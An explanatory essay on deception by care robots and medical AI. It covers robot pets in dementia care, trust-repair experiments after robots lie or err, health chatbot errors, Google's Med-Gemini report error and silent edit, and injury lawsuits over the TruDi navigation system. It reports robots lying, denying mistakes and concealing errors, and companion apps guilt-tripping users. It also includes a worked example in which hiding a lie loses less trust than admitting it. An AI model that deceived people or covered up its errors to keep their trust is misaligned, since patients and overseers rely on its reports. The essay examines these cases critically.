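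This view suits Ingrid better than the others do. A nurse can show her the sensors on Monday, a coo can still be a fitting response to a gentle stroke on Tuesday, and no correction is needed on either day. But seeing a robot as an animal can have more serious consequences than seeing it as a machine. A member of staff told Koh and colleagues about a resident who could not walk safely alone but kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat, which did not need it. She became irritated when staff stopped her.

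Someone also has to decide what counts as "appropriate". If busy staff decide by how quiet a resident is, they will accept almost any pretence. A better test is how Ingrid would react on a clear day to being told what had happened. If she would laugh at hearing that she had chatted to the seal, the chat did her no wrong. But if she would be humiliated to learn that nurses had sent her to bed early so that "the baby" could sleep, they should not have done it.

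### Who objects to the illusion

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* reports a June 2020 survey of 825 Americans, whose average age was 64. Of these, 69.3 percent were uncomfortable with the idea of mistaking a talking companion for a human if they had dementia. This included 73 percent of those aged 65 or over and 64 percent of younger respondents. In the full sample, 68.7 percent doubted that such a companion would make them less lonely.

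These people might object less to a robot cat, since mistaking a machine for a pet is a smaller error than mistaking it for a person. The sample was also about 95 percent white and unusually well educated. Sixteen people commented that if they had dementia, they would not care, and others said they could not predict how they would feel.

Younger adults asked about robot pets for other people were much less concerned. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 67 exhibition visitors, average age 28, after they had handled Paro, a robot dinosaur and the Joy for All pets. Forty of them (60 percent) had no ethical concerns, and only four mentioned deception. But when the researchers listed deception among possible problems, its average rating was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 7, compared with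 4.72 for unequal access because of cost. Deception evidently doesn't occur to many people until someone raises it, so a low rate of spontaneous complaints is weak evidence that they approve.

Healthcare professionals disagree about robot pets. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* draws on interviews with 20 clinicians and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. One saw no ethical problem with a purring robot cat as long as the patient felt comfortable and the robot did not replace people. Another, a doctor, thought that dignity was at stake. The doctor had no objection to a stuffed toy, but felt that staff presented Paro to patients as something else.

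Field studies can show whether the feared harms occur. In the four-week study by van Maris and colleagues, most of the 14 older adults became only slightly or moderately attached to Pepper. Two became highly attached, and both had interacted with the version that displayed emotions. Four people said they would miss the robot, including two who had scored low on the attachment questionnaire, so the questionnaire may have missed some attachment. The few who called the robot deceptive still found this acceptable because they thought it would have seemed too machine-like without emotions. These findings are hard to apply to Ingrid, who has dementia and whose robot looks like an animal.

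### Why staff worry less than ethicists

Koh and colleagues interviewed 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Seven interviewees had used robot pets with residents. None of the seven reported concern about residents taking the robots for real animals, and some thought it helped. The clearest warning came from an interviewee who had never used one, who feared that residents would become distressed when they noticed that the animal never ate or drank, and wanted staff to introduce it as a robot.

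Part of the difference is that staff who use the robots see whether a resident smiles, sleeps or starts talking again. One staff member described a woman who could barely hold a conversation but would answer questions about the cat. Staff also see the problems, such as the trips to fetch milk and a woman who would not let anyone else hold her robot, which they treat as risks to manage. Their experience should count heavily against a prediction that robot pets usually cause distress.

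It counts much less against Sparrow, who never denied that deluded people feel better. A nurse can see that Ingrid is calm on Tuesday, but not whether her mistake makes her life worse in a way she doesn't feel. Staff could learn more about that by asking her on Monday.

Carers may also have grown used to this kind of deception. In dementia units they already go along with many false beliefs, so a resident's belief that a robot cat is alive hardly stands out. They benefit from the robots too, because a contented resident needs less attention. One praised robot pets as an activity that "really does itself" when there were too few staff for painting or baking. The interviews could easily have missed carers' doubts, since the questions were about the practicalities of introducing the robots and the researchers looked for ethical views in the transcripts afterwards.

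But habituation can't be the whole explanation, because the exhibition visitors had no routine to get used to and were not very worried either. Like the staff, they were judging a case where someone else was deceived. A care home could separate these explanations by asking new staff for their views before they use the robots and again six months later, while recording how often residents become distressed. If worries faded just as quickly where residents had been upset, habituation would be the more likely cause.

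### What to tell residents and families

Only seven of the 26 studies in the review describe how staff introduced the robot. Staff clearly identified it as a robot in four studies, left open what it was in two, and treated a baby-like robot as a human baby in one. No study reports telling participants afterwards what the robot was.

A good introduction to a robot pet is short and concrete. In one hospital study, a staff member told a patient that Paro was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers, and that it would respond if he talked to it. Ingrid could understand this on most days, and knowing it doesn't spoil the pleasure of holding the robot. But staff also told the patient that Paro seemed to like him, which partly undermined the honest introduction.

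Wang and colleagues advise staff to check how the person is that day, and to go along with a mistaken belief without adding to it. Staff can do this by describing what the robot does and not inventing what it wants. They can truthfully say "It's purring", but not "The cat is waiting for you", which carers in one study used to get people out of bed. If Ingrid talks to the seal without asking about it, a nurse can ask whether she ever kept animals.

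If Ingrid asks whether the robot is alive, the nurse should tell her the truth, "No, it's a robot, but it moves when you stroke it. Would you like to hold it?" Ingrid risks only a moment's disappointment, whereas a resident who asks about her dead husband may grieve all over again when she is told. Ingrid's question also suggests that she already has doubts. In one study, a daughter whose mother asked if Paro was a seal replied by asking where it might have come from. That kept the conversation going but left a sincere question unanswered. If the truth upsets Ingrid, the nurse doesn't need to repeat it, and can put the robot away if it keeps troubling her.

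If a resident's belief that the pet is alive puts her at risk, staff should correct it without waiting for her to ask. For example, if she gets up to fetch milk for a robot cat, they can tell her that the cat doesn't drink and offer to sit with her. Staff also need a plan for cleaning the pet and changing its batteries, because one resident screamed and searched for her robot dog when staff took it away.

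Families should hear before the first session what the robot is, who will pay for it and why staff think it may help. They should also know that their relative may sometimes believe it is alive, and what staff will say if asked whether it is. Otherwise a son may walk in, find his mother feeding a toy and conclude that staff are making fun of her. He may also know that she always disliked cats or hated being fooled. Most of the professionals interviewed in Switzerland, Germany and Italy favoured letting people record their wishes about such technology before their dementia progressed. One added that staff must respect a patient's dislike of a robot in the moment.

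### Companions that say they care

A talking companion robot can tell people what it feels, whereas with Paro they have to guess. Ryan, a robot in the review with an animated female face, could say it was hungry. One resident later said they would have liked to take Ryan out to dinner, "but she wasn't hungry".

Large language models make such claims far more varied and personal. Hyodol, a South Korean doll in the form of a young child, uses one to talk like an affectionate grandchild with older people who live alone. Companion apps such as Replika can tell users that they matter and remember their troubles. The scheme by Babel and colleagues places a machine that claims to have feelings at the most deceptive level. The survey of American adults also applies more directly to these products than to robot pets, because its questions were about a talking companion.

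Talking companions come closer than Paro to meeting Danaher's standard of completeness, since they can give reasons for the worry they express and ask about it again the next day. But many do worse on consistency. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints that the user was leaving too soon. Danaher says that a robot that signals affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. By his test, a companion that professes love and makes a lonely person feel guilty for going to bed is deceptive.

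Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. This addresses the mistake that most people in the American survey objected to, but users who know they are talking to a machine may still believe it when it says "I missed you". Developers could keep much of the warmth by having the companion show attention without claiming a feeling, as in "You told me yesterday that your knee hurt. How is it today?"

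## Experiments on trust after a robot lies or errs

Someone who confides in a companion app or follows a robot's exercise plan may later find out that it misled them. Researchers have studied how this affects people's trust and whether anything the machine says afterwards can restore it. They call attempts to restore trust "trust repair", and mostly compare apologies, explanations, promises and denials. They usually define trust as a willingness to depend on someone or something whose actions one can't fully check or control.

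### A false warning on the way to the hospital

The best-known experiment on a lying robot comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard had 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory drive a simulated car. The drivers had to rush a friend to hospital and were told that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, a robotic assistant said it had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 miles per hour.

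There were no police. On arrival, the simulation told the drivers so and had them ask the assistant why it had given them false information. Each driver got one of five replies:

| Reply | What the robot said | Did it admit deceiving the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare apology | "I am sorry." | No |
| Apology with admission | It was sorry for deceiving the driver | Yes |
| Emotional apology | It was sorry from the bottom of its heart and asked forgiveness for the deception | Yes |
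| Apology with explanation | It was sorry, and had deceived the driver for fear of reckless driving | Yes |
| No apology | The driver had arrived | No |

Many people had believed the warning. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a University of Naples review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reports that 45 percent of the laboratory drivers and 31 percent of the online drivers followed the robot's advice. The laboratory drivers said they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

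Trust fell after every reply, and no apology fully restored it. Online, trust fell least after the bare "I am sorry." Among the replies that admitted the deception, the one with an explanation did best. The laboratory group had only about four people per reply, too few to rank the replies.

The text of the Naples review reports the opposite result, that the bare apology left trust lower than the other replies did. But the review's table refers to a lower change in trust, which here means a smaller loss, so the text probably misstates the result.

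### Why the bare apology did best

Rogers and colleagues think the bare apology worked because people assume that false information from a machine is a malfunction. Drivers who heard only "I am sorry" knew there were no police but could blame a faulty sensor. Kneer (2020) found in *Can a robot lie?* that people are as willing to call a robot's deception a lie as a human's, and that they blame the robot as much. The drivers probably didn't realise that the robot had lied, so their response doesn't necessarily show that they excused a lie.

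The result is therefore a poor argument for short apologies. Drivers who got the fuller replies learned that the robot would deceive them when it judged this useful, and they were right to trust it less. Those who got only an apology weren't told this and trusted the robot more than it deserved.

A company could arrive at the same wording without meaning to hide anything. Suppose the maker of a care robot tests five messages for the robot to use after it has misled a patient, and keeps the one with the highest trust ratings. That message may well be the one that conceals the most. Software that learns from users' ratings could also come to use such a message without anyone having chosen it.

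In a hypothetical example, admitting a lie lowers a patient's trust in a robot by 2 points on a ten-point scale, while hiding it lowers trust by 5 points if she finds out and not at all if she doesn't. Hiding the lie then loses less trust on average if the chance of discovery is below 40 percent, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. But a care robot talks to the same people every day, and if each hidden lie has a 10 percent chance of coming out, the chance that the patient discovers at least one of ten is about 65 percent. If she never discovers any, the company keeps her trust, but she continues to rely on a robot that lies to her.

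### Ability, benevolence and integrity

A single trust score doesn't show which aspect of a robot people have stopped trusting. Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* divides trustworthiness into three standard dimensions. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is concern for the other person beyond one's own interests, and integrity is honesty and keeping to a set of principles.

Suppose a robot records how much a patient drinks after surgery, and logs 600 millilitres when she has drunk 200. A nurse who notices the mistake will doubt the robot's ability. If she learns that the software had detected the error and kept displaying the wrong figure, she will doubt its integrity too. And if the manufacturer designed it that way to keep its error statistics low, she has reason to doubt that anyone involved cares about the patient. The nurse can make up for poor ability by measuring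 the patient's intake herself, but poor integrity is harder to work around because she relies on the robot's reports to know when to check.

Experiments support the distinction between failures of competence and failures of integrity. The laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) found that failures of competence mainly reduced trust in a robot's performance, while failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust. The Naples review describes a study in which a robot denied its mistake and blamed its human partner. People then rated it as less trustworthy, kind and responsible, and entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game, but they didn't think it less intelligent. Only 14 people took part, so the study illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

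Trust also seems harder to repair after a harmful choice than after an error. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people followed a virtual human or robot partner through a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired all three dimensions of trust, while explaining the choice repaired only trust in the partner's ability. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

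A lie told for a patient's own good is deliberate. If a robot hid a worrying pulse reading and later explained that it did so to let the patient sleep, he might accept that its sensor works but still doubt its honesty. An honest explanation won't necessarily restore every kind of trust, and sometimes it shouldn't.

Research on people suggests another reason to conceal a breach of integrity. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) found that apologies worked better after failures of competence, and denials after failures of integrity. A denial leaves room for doubt about the dishonesty, which an apology would confirm. Esterwood and Robert cite two robot studies with the same pattern.

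Denial can backfire, though. In an experiment with 82 people, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019, *I Don't Believe You*) had a robot break a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game. People were most likely to retaliate when the breach seemed to be one of integrity and the robot denied it. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf also found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whichever kind of trust the robot had broken.

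### Three mistakes in a warehouse

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, at the University of Michigan, have run a series of online experiments on repeated errors. Participants work in a virtual warehouse, where a robot brings them ten boxes and they check each serial number against a screen. The robot gets the third, sixth and ninth boxes wrong, and after each error it says the same sentence:

| Repair | What the robot said |
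|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." |
| Denial | It had picked the correct box, so something else must have gone wrong |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." |

*Do You Still Trust Me?* reports results from the first 164 participants. Promises produced the highest ratings for benevolence and explanations the highest for integrity, but the robot's choice of statement made no significant difference to ratings of its ability. This is to be expected, since what a robot says does not change how well it reads serial numbers.

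*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested with 240 participants whether apologies, explanations, promises or denials could restore trust after a robot repeatedly violated it. None fully restored the robot's perceived overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, while denials were consistently the least effective.

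The wording of the repairs limits what such experiments can show. "That was the wrong serial number" admits the error but gives no cause, such as a damaged label. The robot twice breaks its promise to do better, at the sixth and ninth boxes. The denial is a lie that participants can disprove by looking at the screen, so it tests how people respond to a concealment that fails at once. The bare apology in the driving experiment tested how they respond to one that succeeds. Together, the results suggest that a cover-up lowers trust if people notice it and raises trust if they don't.

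It is also unclear whether trust should have recovered. A robot that gets three boxes in ten wrong does not deserve the trust people had in it before they saw it work. But Esterwood reasonably warns, in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023), that a robot may not get the opportunity to do better even after it has learned from its mistakes. Nurses who have learned to ignore a robot's fall alarms would not notice that an update had fixed the alarms. They would need to see test results from the new version, because another apology would not be evidence that it worked better.

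Other experiments have had mixed results on how well trust repairs work. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*, counted seven earlier robot studies of apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that they reduced it. Their own experiment, with 100 people, suggests that a repair's success depends partly on people's attitudes to working with robots, particularly after the second error. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that justifications, promises and even denials worked in a game.

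Pooled results are a better guide than any one of these experiments. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all of which compared an attempt to repair trust with saying nothing. The repairs had a statistically significant effect, and apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the effect so small that it is "not practically meaningful".

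In an online experiment, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way for a robot to repair trust after breaking it repeatedly, and that it also reduced people's discomfort. In a clinic, the most useful compensation would be to correct the mistake, for instance by having a nurse redo a measurement. A free month of a subscription might also raise trust ratings, but it would not make the next measurement more accurate.

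### Robots that seem to have feelings

An apology implies regret, so its effect might depend on whether the listener thinks a robot can feel regret. A 400-person version of the warehouse experiment tested this. Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot seemed of conscious experience, such as fear or joy, and of intentional agency, such as planning and self-control. One group of 80 then heard apologies, another heard denials and a third heard promises. For comparison, a fourth group had a silent robot that made errors, and a fifth had a robot that made none.

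Apologies and denials repaired trust more effectively among people who believed the robot had more conscious experience. The experiment found no such effect for promises, and beliefs about the robot's agency made no difference to any of the three repair strategies. Among people who saw the robot as highly conscious, apologies and denials still worked after several errors, which conflicts with the idea that repairs always fail after three mistakes. The experiment measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so the results may reflect a tendency for people who readily see minds in machines to be more forgiving.

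A designer could still take this as a reason to make robots look more sensitive, which would mean faking a feeling to win back trust lost through an error. The researchers warn that this may be dishonest, and that an effective apology from an incapable robot could lead people to trust it when they should not.

A lifelike manner can also make a robot's errors more damaging. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had 50 healthy men talk with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" with half of the men, and said the same things while staying still with the others. Pepper chatted with each man, then tried to change his mind about which item would be most useful on a desert island and how to rank five paintings.

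After two faultless rounds, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices illogically. Trust dropped sharply in both groups. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the robot's influence on people's choices fell by more than half, but the loss of trust clearly carried over into those choices only with the expressive Pepper. The men who met the expressive Pepper also showed more activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds, as if someone had been rude to them. The researchers call their analysis linking brain activity, hormones and choices exploratory. The sample included no women or patients.

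The finding could reassure anyone who fears that people will trust a charming robot whatever it does, but these were social errors, and people may draw the wrong lesson from them. A patient might stop believing a robot's pulse readings because it interrupted her, though the interruption is little evidence about the accuracy of its pulse sensor. She might equally believe a faulty reading from a robot that listens politely.

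### Deception that people enjoyed

Deception doesn't always reduce trust, and people sometimes like it. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 experiments, published between 2010 and 2023, in which researchers programmed a robot to deceive. The experiments had 2,663 participants in all, 1,565 of them from a single study. The methods differed too much to combine the results into one estimate.

Trust fell in several experiments after a robot lied or erred. In a memory card game with 37 people, a robot gave wrong suggestions, and participants then saw it as less reliable and were less willing to accept its advice. Trust also fell when a robot moved towards one target and then switched to another. However, misleading movements made games more entertaining, and people saw them as a sign of strategy.

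A robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors was likewise more engaging than an honest one. In some games it changed its hand after seeing the other player's, and people described this as deliberate cheating and judged its character harshly. In others it announced the wrong winner, which people more often attributed to a mistake or a design flaw, just as people in the driving experiment took a machine's spoken falsehood for a malfunction. Healthcare chatbots mostly produce statements, so patients may be slow to suspect that a company has designed some of those statements to mislead.

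An exercise study by Katie Winkle and colleagues (2021) comes closest to rehabilitation. One version of their robot expressed pleasure at meeting and working with the participant, and another claimed to share their exercise preferences. People did more voluntary repetitions with these robots than with a socially neutral one, and rated them as more trustworthy. Most thought the robots were either not deceptive or acceptably deceptive. This kind of pretence has a real benefit if it helps someone recover, but the study also shows that a high trust rating is not evidence that a robot is honest.

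Learning that a robot had secretly shared out the wins in a game did not make players less willing to play again. They had little at stake, however. A patient who discovers that a robot has misreported her blood pressure has much more reason to object.

### Wrong advice from health chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments, many of them online, that are unrelated to medicine. The 400-person warehouse experiment took each participant 15 to 25 minutes, and the penalty for a wrong box was one point. A patient may live with a care robot for months, depend on it when ill and be unable to replace it. We can't tell from the warehouse experiment whether such a patient would forgive the robot more because it has helped her before, or less because an error has hurt her.

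Experiments with health assistants suggest that people often don't notice the error in the first place. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* compared voice assistants that repeated a medical question back correctly with others that garbled it. Participants said that a bad paraphrase made them doubt the advice immediately. When the paraphrase was right, they felt more confident in the advice that followed, even though it was wrong. An assistant can correctly interpret a question about whether two medicines are safe together and still give the wrong answer.

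People with health training also trust incorrect advice. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, received a mixture of correct and incorrect advice from chatbots. In fairly clear-cut cases, they trusted 72.4 percent of all the advice from a version named ASHA-Bot, including 57.1 percent of the incorrect advice. They were better at telling good advice from bad when the chatbot was presented as coming from the health department, apparently because its official manner made them slow down and think.

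That last result is surprising, because one might expect an official source to make people less critical. It may not hold for patients, who know less and so are less able to check the advice. But it shows that a chatbot's presentation can affect whether people catch its errors, as well as how much they like or trust it.

These experiments concern errors that people have not yet discovered. To learn what happens after people discover them, researchers could study patients who use a health assistant for several months and have agreed in advance that it will sometimes make a harmless mistake, such as naming the wrong waiting room. In one group, the assistant would admit the mistake as soon as the software detected it. In another, it would say nothing, and a staff member would later point out both the mistake and the silence. The researchers could then compare how carefully each group checks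 what the assistant tells them next.

### Trust that matches reliability

Many trust-repair experiments treat higher trust as success. For a patient, success is what researchers call calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use medical advice from chatbots, describes the aim as enough confidence in the advice to consider it and enough doubt to check it.

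Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A mistake here means either accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one:

| What the patient does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Rejects every answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| Checks the doubtful ones | 76 | 4 | 8 |

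If a chatbot is usually right, a patient who accepts its answers at random, at a rate that matches its accuracy, makes more mistakes than one who accepts them all. Patients therefore need to be able to tell which answers to doubt, and an apology that raises or lowers their trust in every answer doesn't help them do that. Mistakes also differ in seriousness, since following a wrong dose can do far more harm than ignoring sound advice to drink more water.

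A system can limit the trust it loses through an error by stating its uncertainty beforehand. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, a virtual partner guided people through a house search and sometimes gave its certainty as a percentage, such as 70 percent that an area was clear. Civilians lost less trust after wrong advice if it had included a percentage, and regained more if the partner apologised. Soldiers showed neither effect. Such percentages, like a chatbot's "I'm not sure", help only if they are accurate.

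After an error, the patient needs to know which of the machine's statements to doubt and for how long. A robot that gave a patient the wrong time for a tablet could tell her the right time, say that it has told the nurse, and ask her to follow the wall chart until an engineer has checked its clock. She can still rely on it to lead her exercises. Her trust in its reminders may stay low for a few days, which is appropriate until someone fixes the fault.

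## What patients are told when medical AI fails

A robot that tells a patient the wrong time to take a tablet can correct itself at once if its software detects the mistake. Other failures of medical AI come to light only when a doctor, a company or a regulator notices something the patient can't see, and the patient then depends on those people to tell them. They handled two recent failures very differently from how a good hospital is supposed to handle a surgeon's mistake.

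### A stroke in the "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of AI models further trained on medical data. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) included a report that one of the models had written about a CT scan of a patient's head. The report listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning brain tissue that had died in an earlier stroke. No part of the brain is called the "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells that help control movement, while the basilar artery supplies the brainstem.

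The paper labelled the report correct. The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the mistake, although the paper had more than 50 authors and medical professionals had reviewed it. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), he flagged it to Google on LinkedIn and wrote to some of the paper's authors. Google then changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post about the models without telling readers, and employees told Moore that "basilar" was a typo. After he publicly criticised the silent edit, Google restored the original word and added a note. The paper still contained the error, with no correction, when The Verge published its article in August 2025, 15 months after the paper appeared.

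A note in the blog post *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) calls "basilar" a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and says the meaning of the report is unchanged. Both claims are plausible. Radiologists dictate many of their reports, so the wrong word could easily appear in the training data, and a radiologist would probably guess which structure the phrase meant.

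Critics thought Google was playing down the error. "Two letters, but it's a big deal," Maulin Shah of the hospital group Providence told The Verge. The article notes that doctors typically treat strokes in the two places very differently. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the phrase was more likely a hallucination (something the model made up) than a typo. Jonathan Chen of Stanford worried more that people stop checking a system that is usually right.

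Google's account and Pencina's can both be true, because a model can pick up a wrong phrase from its training data and repeat it without any check that the structure exists. The word "typo" is misleading because it suggests that someone mistyped a correct finding. The report was also confusing because its next sentence said that no infarction was seen. A radiologist might take that to rule out only a recent stroke, but a patient reading the report would not know which sentence to believe.

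The silent edit was worse than the original error. The blog post presented the report as an example of the model's writing, so the edited version showed text the model had not written. The edit also hid from hospitals that the model could name a body part that doesn't exist. Google later accepted the point, writing on LinkedIn that it was important to show how the model "actually operates".

The blog post also gives a flattering summary of the results. Corrado and Barral correctly write that more than half of the model's CT reports (53 percent of 92 scans) would have led to the same care recommendations as a radiologist's. But they leave out the paper's finding that only 17 percent of the reports were as good as the radiologist's or better. Among the reports with the most serious errors, about half missed a finding and the other half invented one, such as bleeding around the brain. Both the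 paper and the blog post say that the models needed more research before clinical use, and there is no sign that any patient's treatment depended on them.

### Injuries in sinus surgery

The second case involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

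According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about the device in its first three years or so on the market, before the change. Seven were of malfunctions and one was of an injury. The agency has received at least 100 reports since. They describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

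Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022 and that he injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. According to a fundraising appeal for her recovery, doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her operation in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and court orders kept its reporters from seeing the supporting records.

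Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. Both lawsuits were continuing in February 2026. Integra's financial report for the quarter to June described several legal disputes but not these two, and said the company did not expect its legal actions to have a material effect on its finances.

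### Why the number of reports can't show cause

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), roughly nine times as many. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but not evidence that AI was the cause.

The reports don't include how many operations surgeons performed with the system. If surgeons did 1,000 a year before the change and 9,000 after, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. If the number of operations only doubled, reports per operation would have risen more than fourfold.

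A recall or a lawsuit may also prompt hospitals to report problems they would once have ignored. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Other injuries are never reported because the surgeon blamed them on the patient's unusual anatomy.

Wrong positions could also have had causes other than AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a fault that made the screen show the tip of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. The agency attributes the fault to a "software design change" and does not mention AI. According to the FDA (2025), Integra began another recall in October 2025 because some combinations of an adapter and a patient tracker might make the system less accurate. Neither record connects its fault to the two strokes.

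None of this rules out the AI as a cause. A lack of evidence means little when it comes from a database that wasn't designed to establish causes. To find out, investigators would need the system's logs, including the software version and the positions it displayed, and complication rates for operations with and without the AI. The two strokes together are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same surgeon performed both operations.

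### Where a failure can stop

Suppose a navigation system displays an instrument three millimetres from its true position. The software can't detect the error, so it gives no warning.

The surgeon may notice that the camera view doesn't match the screen and stop relying on the screen. The patient is unharmed, and the surgeon may never mention the mismatch. If she doesn't notice it and damages an artery, she may blame herself, because surgeons occasionally injured arteries in such operations long before AI. The hospital then has no reason to contact the maker.

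If the hospital does contact the maker, the maker may conclude that the user was at fault. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the agency that "user confusion" explained some of the reports. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient was harmed. Outsiders can't check these claims because the company would not fully explain each case.

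A regulator can spot patterns across hospitals that no single surgeon would see, if it has people who understand the technology. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that one of the agency's main units for assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The government says it is still recruiting and applies the same standards as before.

Errors can also spread between records before anyone catches them. Shah told The Verge about a note in which someone had recorded a positive cancer test as negative. AI software then read the note and repeated the mistake. A hospital should not tell the patient that the problem is fixed if it has corrected only the original note.

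Even when the doctor knows about a fault, the patient may have trouble judging the doctor's account of it. The surgeon in both TruDi lawsuits had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. The payments don't show that he hid anything from either woman, but a patient whose surgeon says a device was not to blame needs to know whether its seller has paid him.

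### What the FDA must hear, and what patients need not

American rules on device reports set out who must tell whom:

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | FDA | 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases |
| Hospital | Deaths the device may have contributed to | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
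| Hospital | Serious injuries the device may have contributed to | Maker | 10 working days |
| Individual doctor or patient | Nothing, but either may report voluntarily | FDA | None |

These rules don't require anyone to tell the patient. The FDA publishes the reports after removing patients' names and trade secrets, so a patient who searches the database may find an injury like hers but be unable to tell whether the report is about her.

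The reports often lack the details needed to recognise an AI failure. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may concern faults unrelated to AI, such as a dead battery, but some may describe the results of an AI error that nobody recognised. A missed tumour is especially unlikely to produce a report, because the device appears to work normally. The doctor who finds the tumour two years later may not know that software read the first scan. Med-Gemini's mistake fell outside the reporting system because Google was not selling the model as a medical device.

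Recalls can also leave patients uninformed. In 2023, Acclarent wrote to hospitals asking them to stop using the affected curettes with TruDi until they had installed new software, and to pass the warning to their staff. The actions the FDA listed do not include contacting patients whose surgeons had already used the two together. The FDA can order a company to notify people at risk, as it did in 2022 with Philips breathing machines, but it rarely does. American courts generally hold that the maker of a prescription device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor.

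Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, physicians should disclose errors to patients, and the main body that accredits American hospitals has required them since 2001 to inform patients about unanticipated outcomes. Some states also require disclosure by law. In Pennsylvania, for example, hospitals must tell patients about a serious event in writing within seven days. These duties have the advantage of applying whether or not software was involved. But a hospital might tell a patient that the surgeon injured an artery, and consider its duty done, without mentioning that the screen guiding the surgeon may have been wrong.

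### The duty of candour in England

English law requires a fuller account under a statutory duty of candour, which the government introduced after an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital. The duty has applied to National Health Service (NHS) trusts since November 2014 and to other registered care providers since April 2015. It covers unintended or unexpected incidents that cause death or harm above a set level, such as an injury that needs significant further treatment. For NHS trusts, it also covers incidents that could still lead to such harm.

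The provider must tell the patient or family about the incident in person as soon as reasonably practicable. It must truthfully give all the facts it knows, explain what it will investigate next, apologise, and follow up in writing. A stroke during sinus surgery would almost certainly require this disclosure. If the hospital knew that the navigation screen had shown the wrong position, it would have to say so, even before anyone had established whether the error caused the stroke.

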